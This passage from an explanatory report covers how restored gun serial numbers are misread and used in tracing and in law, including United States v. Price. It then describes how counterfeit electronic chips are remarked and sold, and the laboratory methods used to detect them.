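| N | 11.8% | 10% | H or A |
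| D | 0.9% | 8% | 0 |

The three worst letters in the exercise, G, Q and S, were all missing from the proficiency tests. A laboratory could therefore have a perfect test record and still have trouble with a gun whose number begins with a G. The plates with these letters had been ground to about the same depth as the others, so the letters' shapes are probably to blame. A Q differs from a zero only in its tail, and 19 of the 23 wrong readings of Q were zeros. But similar shapes did not always cause confusion. Nobody misread a 6 or a 7, although a 6 resembles a C or a G.

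Waszczuk and colleagues warn against treating any of this as an error rate for forensic examiners. More than half of the readers in the exercise had no training. If a reader offered two possibilities for a character, only the first counted, whereas a laboratory would report both. Laboratories also have a second examiner check the result, and the two can discuss any disagreement. In other ways, the study was easier than a real case. The readers had a sheet showing the exact typeface, and the researchers did not count blank answers or proficiency results in which all six characters were wrong.

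People also misread serial numbers that nobody has altered. The researchers cite a Michigan State Police guide that warns about Taurus guns, whose plain capital I looks like a 1, and about a Röhm revolver whose serial numbers begin with a Q that officers often report as a zero. More generally, about 30% of the guns in trace requests are misidentified at first, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023). The centre's staff correct most of these errors by checking the description against reference tables, but in 2021 they couldn't complete 48,164 requests, or 8.5% of the total, because the gun's description was invalid or inadequate.

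### What a partial or doubtful number is worth

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an examiner has a 98% chance of reading each character of an eight-character serial number correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole number right is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%. An examiner who misreads only 2% of characters would therefore still get about one serial number in seven wrong. If the chance per character were 99.5%, the whole number would be right 96% of the time, and at 90% it would be right only 43% of the time.

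Errors probably aren't independent, because deep grinding tends to damage neighbouring characters together. The mistakes would therefore be concentrated in a few bad restorations, and more serial numbers would be entirely correct than the calculation suggests.

Now suppose the examiner reads six characters and reports the other two, both digits, as unreadable. Each could be any of ten digits, which leaves 100 candidate serial numbers. Police can narrow these down by the gun's model and calibre. If the maker's records show that 35 of the 100 numbers went on the same model, and 12 of those guns were made in the right calibre, police have 12 guns to follow up. If each unreadable character could be a letter or a digit, they would have started with 1,296 candidates.

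It also matters which characters are missing. If a maker numbers its guns in one running sequence, losing the last two digits leaves 100 consecutive guns as candidates. They may all be the same model, so knowing the model may not help, though many may have gone to the same few wholesalers. Losing the first two digits leaves 100 guns made at very different times, so knowing the model will probably rule out most of them. Treptow mentions that some makers repeat the last two or three digits at a hidden place on the gun, which would supply the digits missing in the first case. He advises caution when the hidden digits are on a part that somebody could have swapped.

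Leaving an unclear character blank is usually better than confidently recording the wrong one, because the list of possible serial numbers will still include the right gun's. A wrong letter may produce a number that the maker never issued, which the tracing centre can catch. A wrong digit is more dangerous because it often produces the serial number of somebody else's gun. In the plate exercise, readers misread a 3 about 13% of the time, usually as an 8. On a gun, that mistake could send detectives to an unconnected buyer.

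ATF's tracing centre accepts partial serial numbers from guns whose numbers have been obliterated. In 2008, ATF described this as a way for police to identify the guns and develop leads. According to its current fact sheet, ATF still runs an Obliterated Serial Number Program, in which the centre applies forensic expertise to such guns.

### How common erased numbers are

The best recent American figure comes from a survey of ATF agents about trafficking investigations that closed between 2017 and 2021. The agents could identify the kinds of gun involved in 8,055 investigations. Guns with obliterated serial numbers featured in 119 of these (1.5%) and stolen guns in 18.8%, according to ATF's *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked*.

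That is a share of investigations, and it can't be converted into a share of guns, because an investigation counts once whether it involved one erased number or fifty. The agents may also have missed some erased numbers, because they filled in a questionnaire with 11 overlapping categories, sometimes about cases that somebody else had worked on.

Figures from police laboratories give a different impression. In 1974 Chicago's detectives asked for serial numbers to be restored on 530 guns. The two figures can't be compared directly, because policing and guns have changed too much since then and because they measure different things. Police laboratories receive guns taken from the people who ended up with them, whereas federal trafficking investigations often concentrate on the seller and may begin while the guns still have their serial numbers.

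Some traffickers also have less need to erase serial numbers, because privately made guns, which people assemble from kits or parts, often have none. These guns' share of ATF's trafficking investigations rose from 2.7% in 2017 to 5.6% in 2021. They featured in 316 investigations over the five years, well over twice as many as guns with obliterated numbers did.

No count of seized guns can show how common erased numbers are among guns in general. ATF's centre may trace a gun only if somebody used it in a crime or is suspected of doing so, and police find guns where they look for them. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* shows how much these guns differ from others. Of the guns that American dealers sold between 2003 and 2022, 6.7% were sold in 2022. Of the guns that police recovered in 2023 and traced to a sale in that period, 22% were sold in 2022.

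Erased numbers distort the tracing statistics further. ATF traced 79.8% of the crime guns recovered in 2023 to a purchaser. A gun whose number nobody can restore is very unlikely to be in that group, and some police forces may not submit it at all. The published facts about buyers, dealers and the age of crime guns therefore mainly describe the guns whose numbers survived. If traffickers erase numbers more often than other criminals do, the statistics will understate trafficking.

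### Why an erased number suggests trafficking

ATF looks for several signs that a crime gun was trafficked, all of which depend on the serial number. One is that less than three years passed between the last sale by a licensed dealer and the gun's recovery by police. Another is that the person who had the gun isn't the person who bought it, which was true of nearly 56% of the guns traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023. A trace can also show that the buyer bought several guns at once.

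Traces are therefore most dangerous for people whom the records name, or who rely on somebody the records name. A straw purchaser, for example, buys a gun from a dealer for somebody else. If the gun turns up at a crime scene a few months later, the trace leads straight to the purchaser, and several such traces would reveal a pattern. A burglar has less reason to worry, because the trace of a stolen gun leads to the victim. But the number can still connect the burglar to the theft if the victim reported it, so thieves erase numbers too.

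An erased number suggests that somebody expected the gun to be traced, so it is good evidence of illegal dealing somewhere in the gun's history. It is much weaker evidence against the person who has the gun now, because guns change hands many times and the number may have been erased several owners ago.

### The federal offence and *United States v. Price*

Federal law deals with this difficulty by making it a crime, under 18 U.S.C. 922(k), to knowingly possess a gun whose serial number has been removed, obliterated or altered, if the gun has ever been shipped across a state or national border. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the number had been tampered with, but not who did it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Gun Control Act of 1968 originally banned transporting, shipping or receiving such guns across state lines, and Congress added possession in 1990.

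A successful restoration doesn't necessarily help the defendant. In *United States v. Carter* (2005), the number was unreadable to the naked eye but legible under a microscope. A federal appeals court, considering a sentencing rule with similar wording, held that the rule applied if somebody had made the information less accessible.

The constitutional challenge followed a change in how courts apply the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In 2010 another appeals court had upheld 922(k) in *United States v. Marzzarella*, partly because a gun with a serial number is just as useful for self-defence as one without. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the general method courts had been using in such cases and told them to ask whether the amendment's text covers the conduct and, if so, whether the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

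A few months later, in *United States v. Price*, a federal judge in West Virginia applied the new test and held 922(k) unconstitutional. Serial numbers weren't required, or even common, when the states ratified the amendment in 1791, so the judge found no comparable tradition. He also gave the example of a law-abiding owner who removes the number from a lawfully bought gun and leaves the gun to a law-abiding daughter. She would commit a crime by keeping it, though neither had done anything dangerous.

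The full Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in August 2024. It held that the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and that guns with erased numbers aren't among them. The majority saw no good reason for a law-abiding person to prefer such a gun for self-defence. The court therefore didn't need to look for a historical tradition.

The counts of seized guns provide little evidence for or against the court's factual premise, because police don't sample the guns of people who obey the law. The majority relied mainly on the lack of any evident lawful purpose, which seems the stronger ground. The judge's example shows that innocent possession is possible, but not that it is common. The ruling keeps 922(k) enforceable in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and it binds the federal trial courts there. Appeals courts for other regions may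 follow its reasoning but don't have to.

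## How used and low-grade chips are remarked and sold

Chip counterfeiters remove a chip's markings and print a false part number or date code, so that a used or low-grade chip can sell as a new or better one. This differs from filing the number off a gun, which is meant to leave the gun without an identity.

### From scrap board to "new" part

Much of the public knowledge of this trade comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011). Witnesses and senators described a business centred on Shantou and Shenzhen in southern China that mostly used electronic waste from the US and other countries. Workers in Shantou pulled chips off old circuit boards by hand, then washed and sorted them. They sanded away the old markings, sometimes blacktopped the chips to hide the scratches, and printed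 new text. The finished chips went to Shenzhen and other cities for sale in markets or online.

Thomas Sharpe saw some of this in July 2008. He was vice president of SMT Corporation, an American company that tests electronic parts and sells them to the defence industry. In Shantou he watched people wash chips in a river and dry them on the bank. They told him they saw nothing wrong with the work and considered it a green way to reuse good products. In Shenzhen, his interpreter said 30 to 40% of the parts in the market were counterfeit. Local manufacturers bought them openly for 70% less, knowing that up to 15% wouldn't work at all.

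Those figures are one interpreter's estimates, but they suggest that many local buyers knew they were buying cheap used parts and accepted the failures. Buyers abroad were less likely to know the parts were used, because the sellers told foreign brokers that they were new.

Some counterfeiters start with blank chips instead of scrap. Brian Toohey, then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the committee that the association's members had found factories making these blanks, which counterfeiters marked to order whether or not the chips could perform as marked. In an interview with Cole (2019) for *Obsolete and counterfeit electronics remain challenges for the military*, Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, a licensed maker of discontinued chips, raised the possibility that counterfeiters also mark chips after they cross the border. US customs officers couldn't then stop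 the chips for bearing false marks.

Counterfeits usually reach careful buyers through brokers, who resell parts without the maker's authorisation. Senator John McCain described some brokers as little more than a phone and a desk. The committee followed one batch of suspect transistors from a company in Shenzhen to a British distributor, then to a firm in California, and on to a broadcasting equipment company in Massachusetts. That company sent them to a recycler as scrap, in a 72-pound load of surplus parts. The transistors seemed to be in their original packaging, so the recycler sold them as new to a subcontractor in Texas. They ended up in night-vision equipment that Raytheon built for Navy helicopters. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee.

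### What each false marking earns

A newer date code makes old stock saleable. McCain read out a *Business Week* interview with Lu Weilong, a trader near Shantou, who admitted that the dates on his chips were "100 percent fake". The chips came from the 1980s and 1990s, and his customers wanted ones made after 2000.

The same chip sells for more when it is marked as a higher grade. Makers sell many designs in commercial, industrial and military grades, and test that the military ones withstand extreme temperatures. The grade is often part of the part number, so changing a few characters can make a cheap chip pass for an expensive one. Lu's employees also sanded used commercial chips and relabelled them as military. Other counterfeiters mark chips as faster than they are.

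Counterfeiters also change less obvious markings, such as lot codes and countries of origin. Buyers expect the chips in a delivery to match, so a counterfeiter who has gathered them from hundreds of boards gives them all the same lot code. Putting another maker's name on a chip lets an unknown or cheaper brand pass for a sought-after one. Wagner also describes false safety approvals, such as the Underwriters Laboratories mark, which some manufacturers print on parts like fuses and switches to avoid paying for certification.

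Wagner notes that chipmakers have occasionally remarked their own chips, so an older marking under the new one doesn't prove fraud, and an inspector may have to ask the maker about it.

The buyer often gets a chip that works, at least for a while. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, told the Senate committee that it might be nearly impossible to predict how much longer a used chip would work. A commercial chip remarked with a military part number might work in a warm laboratory but fail in an aircraft at high altitude.

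### Seven kinds of counterfeit

Remarking is one of seven categories in a widely used classification, which Guin, Huang and colleagues set out in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* in 2014.

| Kind | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip from an old circuit board, sold as new |
| Remarked | A new or used chip with false markings |
| Overproduced | An extra chip that a contract factory made without the designer's permission |
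| Out of specification or defective | A chip that falls short of the maker's standards |
| Cloned | A copy of another company's design, made by reverse engineering or from stolen design files |
| Forged documentation | A chip with false certificates or a false revision history |
| Tampered | A chip or its software altered to fail, misbehave or leak information |

The categories overlap. A chip taken from a scrap board and given a new date code is both recycled and remarked. Guin and colleagues report that these two categories together make up more than 80% of incidents.

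That share includes only the counterfeits people caught. Overproduced chips come from the same factory as the genuine ones and look the same even under X-ray, according to Wagner. When one fails, the owner may assume it was a genuine part that happened to be faulty. So the other categories may be more common than the reports suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

### The test purchases and the Senate inquiry of 2012

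*DOD Supply Chain* (2012), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the best-known attempt to buy counterfeits on purpose. Investigators at GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and joined two online trading platforms for military-grade parts. They asked for quotes and heard from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. They then made 16 purchases, each from among the cheapest offers. All 16 came from vendors in China, and none of the parts was legitimate.

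The orders were of three types:

- Seven were for real part numbers that were obsolete or rare. All seven deliveries were suspected counterfeits.
- Five were for real part numbers with date codes later than the end of production. All five deliveries were suspected counterfeits.
- Four were for part numbers that didn't exist. The vendors supplied them anyway.

One vendor delivered a memory chip marked 2006 and another delivered one marked 2007, though the maker had last shipped that chip in 2003. Another delivery of the same part number contained a competitor's silicon. Laboratory staff removed the coating from a different part and found traces of another maker's name and part number. Forty vendors offered to sell parts under the invented part numbers.

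GAO warned that its sample couldn't be used to estimate how common counterfeits were, even though all sixteen orders produced fakes. Nine of the orders were for things that no honest seller could have supplied, so they tested the vendors' willingness to cheat. The other seven are more informative, but they were for hard-to-find parts from the cheapest sellers. Sharpe's SMT Corporation, which tested the parts, had a commercial interest in buyers worrying about counterfeits, but in several cases the original maker confirmed that the date was impossible.

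Staff on the Senate inquiry asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies to list suspected counterfeits from a two-year period. The answers covered about 1,800 cases and more than a million parts from over 650 suppliers (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). Staff traced more than 100 cases through the supply chain, and over 70% led to China. The next most common sources were Britain and Canada, where the committee found companies reselling parts from China.

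These counts include only the cases the companies noticed. Some contractors hardly tested their parts, and those that tested carefully would have had more cases to list. When L-3 Communications' distributor wanted to check some memory chips, the seller in China chose the 18 samples. They passed, and the seller then supplied more than 10,000 of the chips, which turned out to be counterfeit. The inquiry also didn't record how many genuine parts the companies bought, so nobody can calculate a counterfeit rate from it.

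Its finding about under-reporting is better supported. The government and its contractors share warnings through a database called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which received only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 combined. Most of the 1,800 cases seem never to have reached the Defense Department or the police.

Toohey told the committee that experts put counterfeits at as much as 15% of the Pentagon's spare and replacement parts. He didn't explain how they had arrived at this figure, and he represented companies that lose sales to counterfeiters. Wagner repeats the figure, citing Toohey's testimony. Guin and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for semiconductor sales as a whole. Neither figure is a measurement, but both could be true because spare parts for old equipment are much more likely to be counterfeit than ordinary chips.

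### The newest counts

ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry, listed 768 parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, but Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* for the organisation attributes 248 of those to a single batch of counterfeit fan assemblies reported by the US government. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 748 for 2025. Excluding the fan assemblies, the annual total stayed between 748 and 807 from 2022 to 2025.

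Around 515 of the 748 were suspected counterfeits. The rest, about 31%, had failed to meet their specification. ERAI seems to count part numbers, so one entry could cover one chip or several thousand.

Independent distributors submitted 48% of the 2025 reports, test laboratories 32%, chip makers 4%, and companies that build finished equipment less than 1%. The count therefore mostly reflects what open-market traders catch and choose to share. The reports are also a poor guide to where counterfeits come from. ERAI's Richard Smith told SMT007 Magazine (2024) that some sellers won't name their own supplier, so the report names the seller instead. An American broker can therefore appear as the source of a chip remarked in Asia.

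Global chip sales rose by more than 25% in 2025, and Akhoundov was surprised that reports didn't rise with them. He suggests that AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit because of their complexity and the controls on them. That can only be part of the explanation, because the remaining growth was still about 17%. A simpler explanation is that 60% of the reported parts were obsolete, and sales of new chips have little to do with demand for obsolete ones.

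### The case of Rogelio Vasquez

Rogelio Vasquez ran a brokerage called PRB Logics from his house in Orange, California. Between July 2009 and May 2016, he bought old and discarded chips from suppliers in China who had sanded, repainted and remarked them, according to *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. He sold them as new parts from Xilinx, Intel, Analog Devices and other makers. Some chips he bought in August 2012 passed through a subcontractor and a contractor into a classified Air Force weapon system.

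ERAI reported PRB Logics for suspect parts in 2011, 2012 and 2013, Heinichen writes in *Independent Distributor Pleads Guilty to Supplying Counterfeits to US Military*. Federal investigators began work only in 2015, according to Snider in *Evaluating Risk*, and it is unclear what first drew their attention. The investigators came from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

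From November 2015, Vasquez sold 106 counterfeit chips to undercover agents for $91,580, or about $860 each. He used the name James Harrison and promised that his suppliers would remark the chips perfectly. One agent told him that some of the chips were for the B-1 bomber and asked for a particular date code, which Xilinx had confirmed was fake. Vasquez told his supplier to print that code, which made it very hard for him to claim that he had been fooled too.

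His largest known sale came in April and May 2016, when he supplied 8,000 counterfeit Intel chips to a company that resold them to defence contractors. He had a testing laboratory in China write two reports on the chips. The customer's version left out the results that would have shown they were used and remarked. According to Snider, the seller also put doctored reports in shipments to persuade customs officers that the contents were genuine.

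Agents searched the house on May 26, 2016. They found 1,307 counterfeit Xilinx chips and $97,362 in cash hidden around the garage, and Vasquez eventually forfeited 169,148 chips in all. He pleaded guilty in January 2019 to wire fraud and to trafficking in counterfeit goods, including military goods. That May, a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $144,000 in restitution.

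Vasquez admitted to trafficking more than 9,000 chips over seven years. If that includes the 8,000 Intel chips, it leaves only about a thousand other chips, which seems low for someone with 169,148 in stock. Snider doubts that anyone will ever find all the chips Vasquez sold.

### Why buyers go to unauthorised sellers

The safest way to avoid a counterfeit is to buy from the maker or an authorised distributor, and the purchasing standards favour this. But it works only while those sellers have the part. Many US military systems are 40 or more years old, and chip makers stop producing most designs long before that. Thomas Kent of Battelle, a non-profit research company, told Cole that the Air Force will be flying the B-52 bomber for a century.

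When supplies of an old chip run out, equipment owners can redesign around a newer one, but testing and approving the new design takes a lot of work. Licensed manufacturers make some discontinued chips, but one of them, Lansdale Semiconductor, told Cole that volumes are often too low to justify taking on another product line. If neither option is practical, owners are left to buy from brokers.

Shortages have the same effect on parts that are still in production. The SIA, Toohey's association, traces the spread of counterfeits partly to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when long waits and rising prices made chips worth faking. More recently, ERAI listed 165 suspect capacitors, which are simple components that store electric charge, during the shortage of 2019. It listed six in 2024 and about 28 in 2025. The CALCE *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park*, held in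 June at the University of Maryland, included a panel on the return of long lead times and of allocation, in which makers ration their output among customers.

Of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025, 36% were still in production. Wagner writes that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate parts in production, which doesn't fit ERAI's recent figures. In 2024, parts that were easy to get appeared in ERAI's reports more than twice as often as those with a long wait. Akhoundov takes this as a sign that availability matters less than people assume, but it could also mean that far more parts are easy to get. Price is also a motive for buyers. Deisz told Cole that smaller subcontractors still use unauthorised sellers to protect their margins or meet a deadline.

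### Have counterfeiters reached AI accelerators?

The fakes that made the news in 2026 were consumer graphics cards, although AI accelerators seem an obvious target because they are scarce and expensive, and buyers in China often can't get them legally. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) reports on a card that had no working memory and whose "die" was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a more realistic fake die on a card that the buyer had hoped to repair. Buyers of broken cards don't expect them to switch on, so even a dummy can go unnoticed at first.

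There seem to be no reports from 2025 or 2026 of data-centre accelerators sold under false markings. Akhoundov's point about complexity is plausible here, because a customer who runs a model on an accelerator will soon notice if it is a much weaker chip. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, because people who buy smuggled accelerators have good reason not to complain, and most of ERAI's reports come from companies that trade in components, not from data centres.

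There is already a trade in salvaged parts. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes repair shops in China that take valuable chips off the dead boards of export-banned GPUs. The remarking business in Shantou started with the same step, but reusing a chip is fraud only if the seller lies about it, and GamersNexus presents the shops as simply doing their jobs. Super Micro was among the brands new to ERAI's list in 2025, but Akhoundov doesn't name the product, and the company sells many products besides AI servers.

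## How laboratories detect a remarked chip

Suppose a broker delivers a tray of black plastic chips marked as industrial-grade parts made in 2012. They are really commercial-grade chips from 2004 that somebody pulled off scrap boards, sanded to remove the old text, blacktopped and printed with new markings. A laboratory normally starts with quick tests that leave the chip intact, and opens the package last. Each test would detect some of these changes and miss others. I-Connect007's *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* describes a case in which suspect memory chips needed seven kinds of analysis, including discussions with the maker, because none was conclusive alone.

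### The box, the paperwork and a first look

Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* recommends starting the inspection before anyone opens the box. Hewett, who has examined suspect parts since 2004, treats old newspaper around the chips as a warning sign. If the packaging seems to come from the factory, he looks for misspelt words and mismatched fonts, and scans the barcodes to check that they match the printed text. These checks cost almost nothing, but they would probably have missed the transistors in Raytheon's night-vision equipment, whose packaging looked original.

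The inspector then compares the chip with the maker's datasheet and, if possible, with a known genuine chip of the same type. Sometimes the date code alone exposes a fake. *Detection of Counterfeit Semiconductors* (Warad, Sangthamma and colleagues) describes a chip that the electronics manufacturer Celestica received from a broker in 2008. Its date code indicated 1996, but the original maker did not produce that part number that year. The 2012 chips in the example would pass this check if the maker was still producing the industrial version then.

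Remarking often leaves faults that are visible under a microscope. A genuine plastic package usually has the same even grain on the top and bottom. Sanding and recoating can make the top smoother, or roughen the small mould marks that are normally smooth. A poor laser leaves burns where it started or finished a letter. Two chips with the same lot code may have logos in different places. A separate I-Connect007 article shows a chip with paint running partway down its sides because somebody had sprayed the top. Leftover solder or socket marks on the metal contacts can also show that a chip isn't new.

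None of this helps an inspector much if they don't know what the genuine chip looks like. At Oklahoma State University, fake TL074 amplifiers, a common and cheap type of chip, turned up in students' laboratory kits for several years. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025) report in *WIP* that staff never learned to recognise them by eye. A microscope revealed differences in the logo, but the brand's genuine chips carry more than one version of it. Hewett adds that rough handling can damage a genuine chip's contacts, so he doesn't reject a part for damaged contacts alone.

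### Solvents and the coating of 2009

Inspectors use solvents to test whether a chip's text or surface will come off. Marking permanence tests check the text. Hewett considers them unreliable for finding counterfeits because most false markings survive them, although they can expose badly cured ink on a ceramic chip. Resurfacing tests look for a coating that the maker didn't apply. One of the earliest was a wipe with acetone, which dissolves ordinary blacktopping. The swab turns black, the texture of the chip's surface changes, and sanding scratches may appear.

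In August 2009, SMT Corporation, Thomas Sharpe's testing company, reported a new coating that acetone didn't affect, so a chip with a false surface could now leave the swab clean. Sharpe (2011), in *Testimony of Thomas Sharpe*, told the Senate committee that counterfeiters had designed this coating specifically to evade the inspections then in use. He gave no direct evidence of their intentions, and a tougher coating might have appealed to them for other reasons. But Hewett, who worked for a different company, also believes that counterfeiters changed materials because they had learned of the acetone test.

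Laboratories responded with stronger tests. SMT Corporation soaked similar genuine and counterfeit chips in Dynasolve 750, a commercial solvent for cured resins, for up to an hour at 80 to 180°C. It was looking for conditions that would strip the new coating without damaging the factory surface. SMT's *Dynasolve 750 Testing* (2010) reports that the solvent consistently removed the coating at 105°C. Hewett prefers to scrape the surface lightly with a sharp blade, which scars genuine plastic but makes a false coating flake. He thinks this is simpler and safer than hot chemicals, at least in experienced hands.

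The hot solvent can also make genuine parts look suspicious. Shacka (2013), in *Evaluation of Solvent Resistance Tests for Counterfeit Part Detection*, tried it at the same temperature on nine types of component that NASA had kept since purchase and believed to be authentic. It removed markings and lifted or dissolved some of the package on seven of the nine. Acetone affected none of them. Shacka used only one part of each type per solvent, so the results don't give a reliable false-alarm rate. A laboratory that relied on the hot solvent alone could still wrongly suspect genuine parts, and treating a known genuine chip in the same way would help it avoid that mistake.

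By the end of 2011, SMT had reported two more counterfeiting processes. One removed markings without needing a new coating, so there was no coating for a solvent to dissolve. The other reconditioned the tops of ceramic chips. Sharpe, who had a commercial interest in such warnings, told the committee that many current techniques were beyond what most open-market suppliers could detect themselves.

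### Surface texture under an electron microscope

Removing the old text can change the chip's surface even if nobody coats it afterwards. An electron microscope, which can keep the high and low points of a rough surface in focus at the same time, may reveal the change. SMT Corporation (2011) showed the Senate committee genuine and suspect surfaces side by side at 5,000 times magnification, 25 times what Hewett recommends for ordinary close inspection.

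Here too, the laboratory needs a genuine chip for comparison, preferably from the same factory and period, because makers use different materials. The method may also fail when counterfeiters start with blank chips, as some do, because there is no old text to remove and the surface may look untouched.

### X-rays and sound

An X-ray image shows the size and position of the die and the fine wires that connect it to the contacts. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (Tehranipoor, 2018) presents five chips that look alike in photographs, apart from scratches on two of them. X-rays revealed that one of the five had a different die, and a three-dimensional scan showed that it also lacked a connection the other four had.

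Mismatches like this are common because some counterfeiters sort scrap chips by shape. The trade magazine Circuits Assembly reports that chips from different makers, with very different functions, can end up in the same batch if they have the same dimensions and number of leads. X-rays would be less useful for the 2012 chips in the example, because commercial and industrial versions usually contain the same die.

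X-rays can also mislead an inspector or harm the chip. In a second case from 2008, odd bright lines that Celestica's analysts saw in an X-ray image turned out to be part of the chip's normal design. In a 2018 conference tutorial, Forte and Chakraborty reported that heavy X-ray doses significantly degraded flash memory made with older manufacturing processes but hardly affected the programmable chips in the same experiments.

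X-ray fluorescence is a different test that identifies materials. The instrument fires X-rays at the chip, and each element in it gives off X-rays of characteristic energies. The test could well expose the chips in the example. Many manufacturers stopped using lead in contact plating in the mid-2000s, when European rules restricted it. If the markings describe a lead-free part and the instrument finds lead, Hewett considers it reasonable to assume that somebody has altered the chip. He once tested a part that showed no gold or silver, opened it and found no die inside. The test can't detect the remarking if the chip's materials are consistent with its false label.

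Acoustic microscopes send sound through a liquid into the chip, typically at frequencies above 10 megahertz, about 500 times the highest frequency people can hear. A detector maps the echoes from the boundaries between materials. The image shows where layers inside the package have separated, which can happen if somebody heats a damp chip to remove it from a board.

This is how Celestica caught the part with the bright lines. Its outside matched the supplier's description, but layers had separated in both samples. The analysts then cut through one sample and found cracks beside the die, which they took as a clear sign that somebody had removed the part from a board and sold it as new.

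ASM International, a society of materials engineers, describes memory chips that had passed visual inspection at high magnification and a 3D X-ray scan. An acoustic image showed an unusual patch in the middle of each package. Users can normally program this type of chip only once. Somebody had etched a hole in the package so they could erase the old contents, filled the hole with a similar epoxy and relabelled the part as new.

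Internal damage is a possible sign that a chip was altered or used before, but also that it was improperly handled or stored, according to SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy (AM) Test Methods* (2016), so it isn't always evidence of fraud. A used chip that was removed from its board without damage may look normal.

### Electrical tests

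The simplest electrical tests put a small voltage across the chip's contacts and plot the current. A wrong die or a broken wire changes the curve. More thorough tests run the chip and compare its speed, power use and outputs with the datasheet. They are the best way to find out whether a chip works properly, but testing a complex chip this way requires expensive equipment and specially written programs.

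A test that reliably detects one set of counterfeits can miss others. Mehraban and colleagues measured the supply current of 21 TL074 chips, 13 genuine and eight fake. The genuine chips drew an average of 1.89 milliamps per amplifier, and the fakes 0.42. Both groups varied so little that the researchers could set a cut-off at 0.63 milliamps, more than nine standard deviations from either average. By their calculation, mistakes should have been extremely rare. But when students used the test in spring 2025, some fakes passed it and then failed in the circuit. The researchers think these fakes probably came from other batches. Their calculation covered only fakes like the eight they had measured.

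False grades are particularly hard to detect because commercial and industrial chips often differ mainly in how much testing they received after assembly. A commercial chip relabelled as industrial may therefore work normally at room temperature. A laboratory can test it over the full industrial temperature range, but some commercial chips are good enough to pass, so the test would not reveal their false labels.

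Age is sometimes easier to measure. Transistors slow down with use, so signals take longer to cross a used chip than a new one. But the difference may be small, and new chips also vary in speed. Laboratories can also run a chip at high voltage or temperature to try to make it fail early. According to Forte and Chakraborty, this uses up months or years of the chip's working life, so a buyer may not want the chips that pass.

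### Comparing the die with the label

To inspect the die, a laboratory has to open the package. It usually dissolves a plastic package with acid, and can cut or prise the lid off a ceramic one. Under a microscope, the die often shows markings such as the maker's name or logo, a part number, a copyright year or an internal code. These are good evidence because a counterfeiter who changes the outside of a package normally leaves the die alone. In Celestica's first case, the die carried an old design year, which supported the suspicion raised by the date code.

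A mismatch can be innocent. Designs stay in production for years, so a genuine chip made in 2012 may contain a die with a 2003 copyright date. A copyright date later than the chip's stated manufacture date would be much harder to explain. Makers also sell one die under several part numbers, and some license their designs to other companies, whose names may appear on the silicon. Hewett warns that an inspector who doesn't know about these arrangements may condemn a genuine part. The surest check is to open a known genuine chip and compare the two dies.

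Opening the package might not expose the 2012 chips in the example. If the commercial and industrial versions share a die, the inspector would destroy the chip and find a die that matches the label. A few minutes of testing with acetone or a blade would have revealed more. Tehranipoor wrote that no test could identify a counterfeit with complete confidence without destroying the chip, but even a destructive test may not reveal a false grade.

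A laboratory can see the die of some modern chips without opening the package, because silicon lets certain infrared light through. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shone this light through the backs of chips in very thin packages and photographed the lowest metal layers with a slightly modified digital camera. It worked on chips already in a finished product. The images show a chip's larger features but not its smallest structures, so they might reveal a different design but not a subtle change. The light has to reach the silicon, so the method probably wouldn't work through the black plastic of the chips in the example.

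### Traces of an earlier marking

Traces of the old text sometimes survive under the coating. Inspectors call them ghost markings, and recovering them is the closest thing in chip inspection to restoring a filed-off gun number. One of GAO's test purchases had them. Acetone or a blade may uncover the markings, and according to Semiconductor Digest's *Counterfeits Caught by C-SAM® Acoustic Microscope Screening*, an acoustic microscope can also detect remnants of ink or laser text beneath blacktopping without altering the surface. The inspector of the spray-painted chip kept examining it after the fraud was obvious, partly to find out what the chip had originally been.

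A gun examiner looks for deformed metal, which can remain after the characters are gone. The trace on a blacktopped chip is instead a part of the original ink or laser mark that sanding failed to remove. If the old text is completely gone, there is probably nothing left to recover.

A restored gun number identifies one gun, whereas the old text on a chip is usually a part number or date code shared with many other chips. If the chips in the example had a commercial part number and a 2004 date beneath the coating, that would be strong evidence against the seller, especially if the maker confirmed that it hadn't remarked them. It wouldn't show who first bought the chips, which equipment they came from or who threw that equipment away. An old lot code might lead investigators to the customers who received that lot, but the chips have since passed through a finished product, a recycler and at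 least one dealer.

Ghost markings can still show something about how the batch was put together. If five chips with the same new date code have five different old ones, somebody has collected them from several sources.

Memory chips may be an exception, because a personal file left on one could lead an investigator to its previous user, which a recovered part number almost never would. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) examined USB drives and found that some already contained data, and that most of these came from particular suppliers. Some of the flash chips inside also had stamps that suggested reuse.

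### Automated detection

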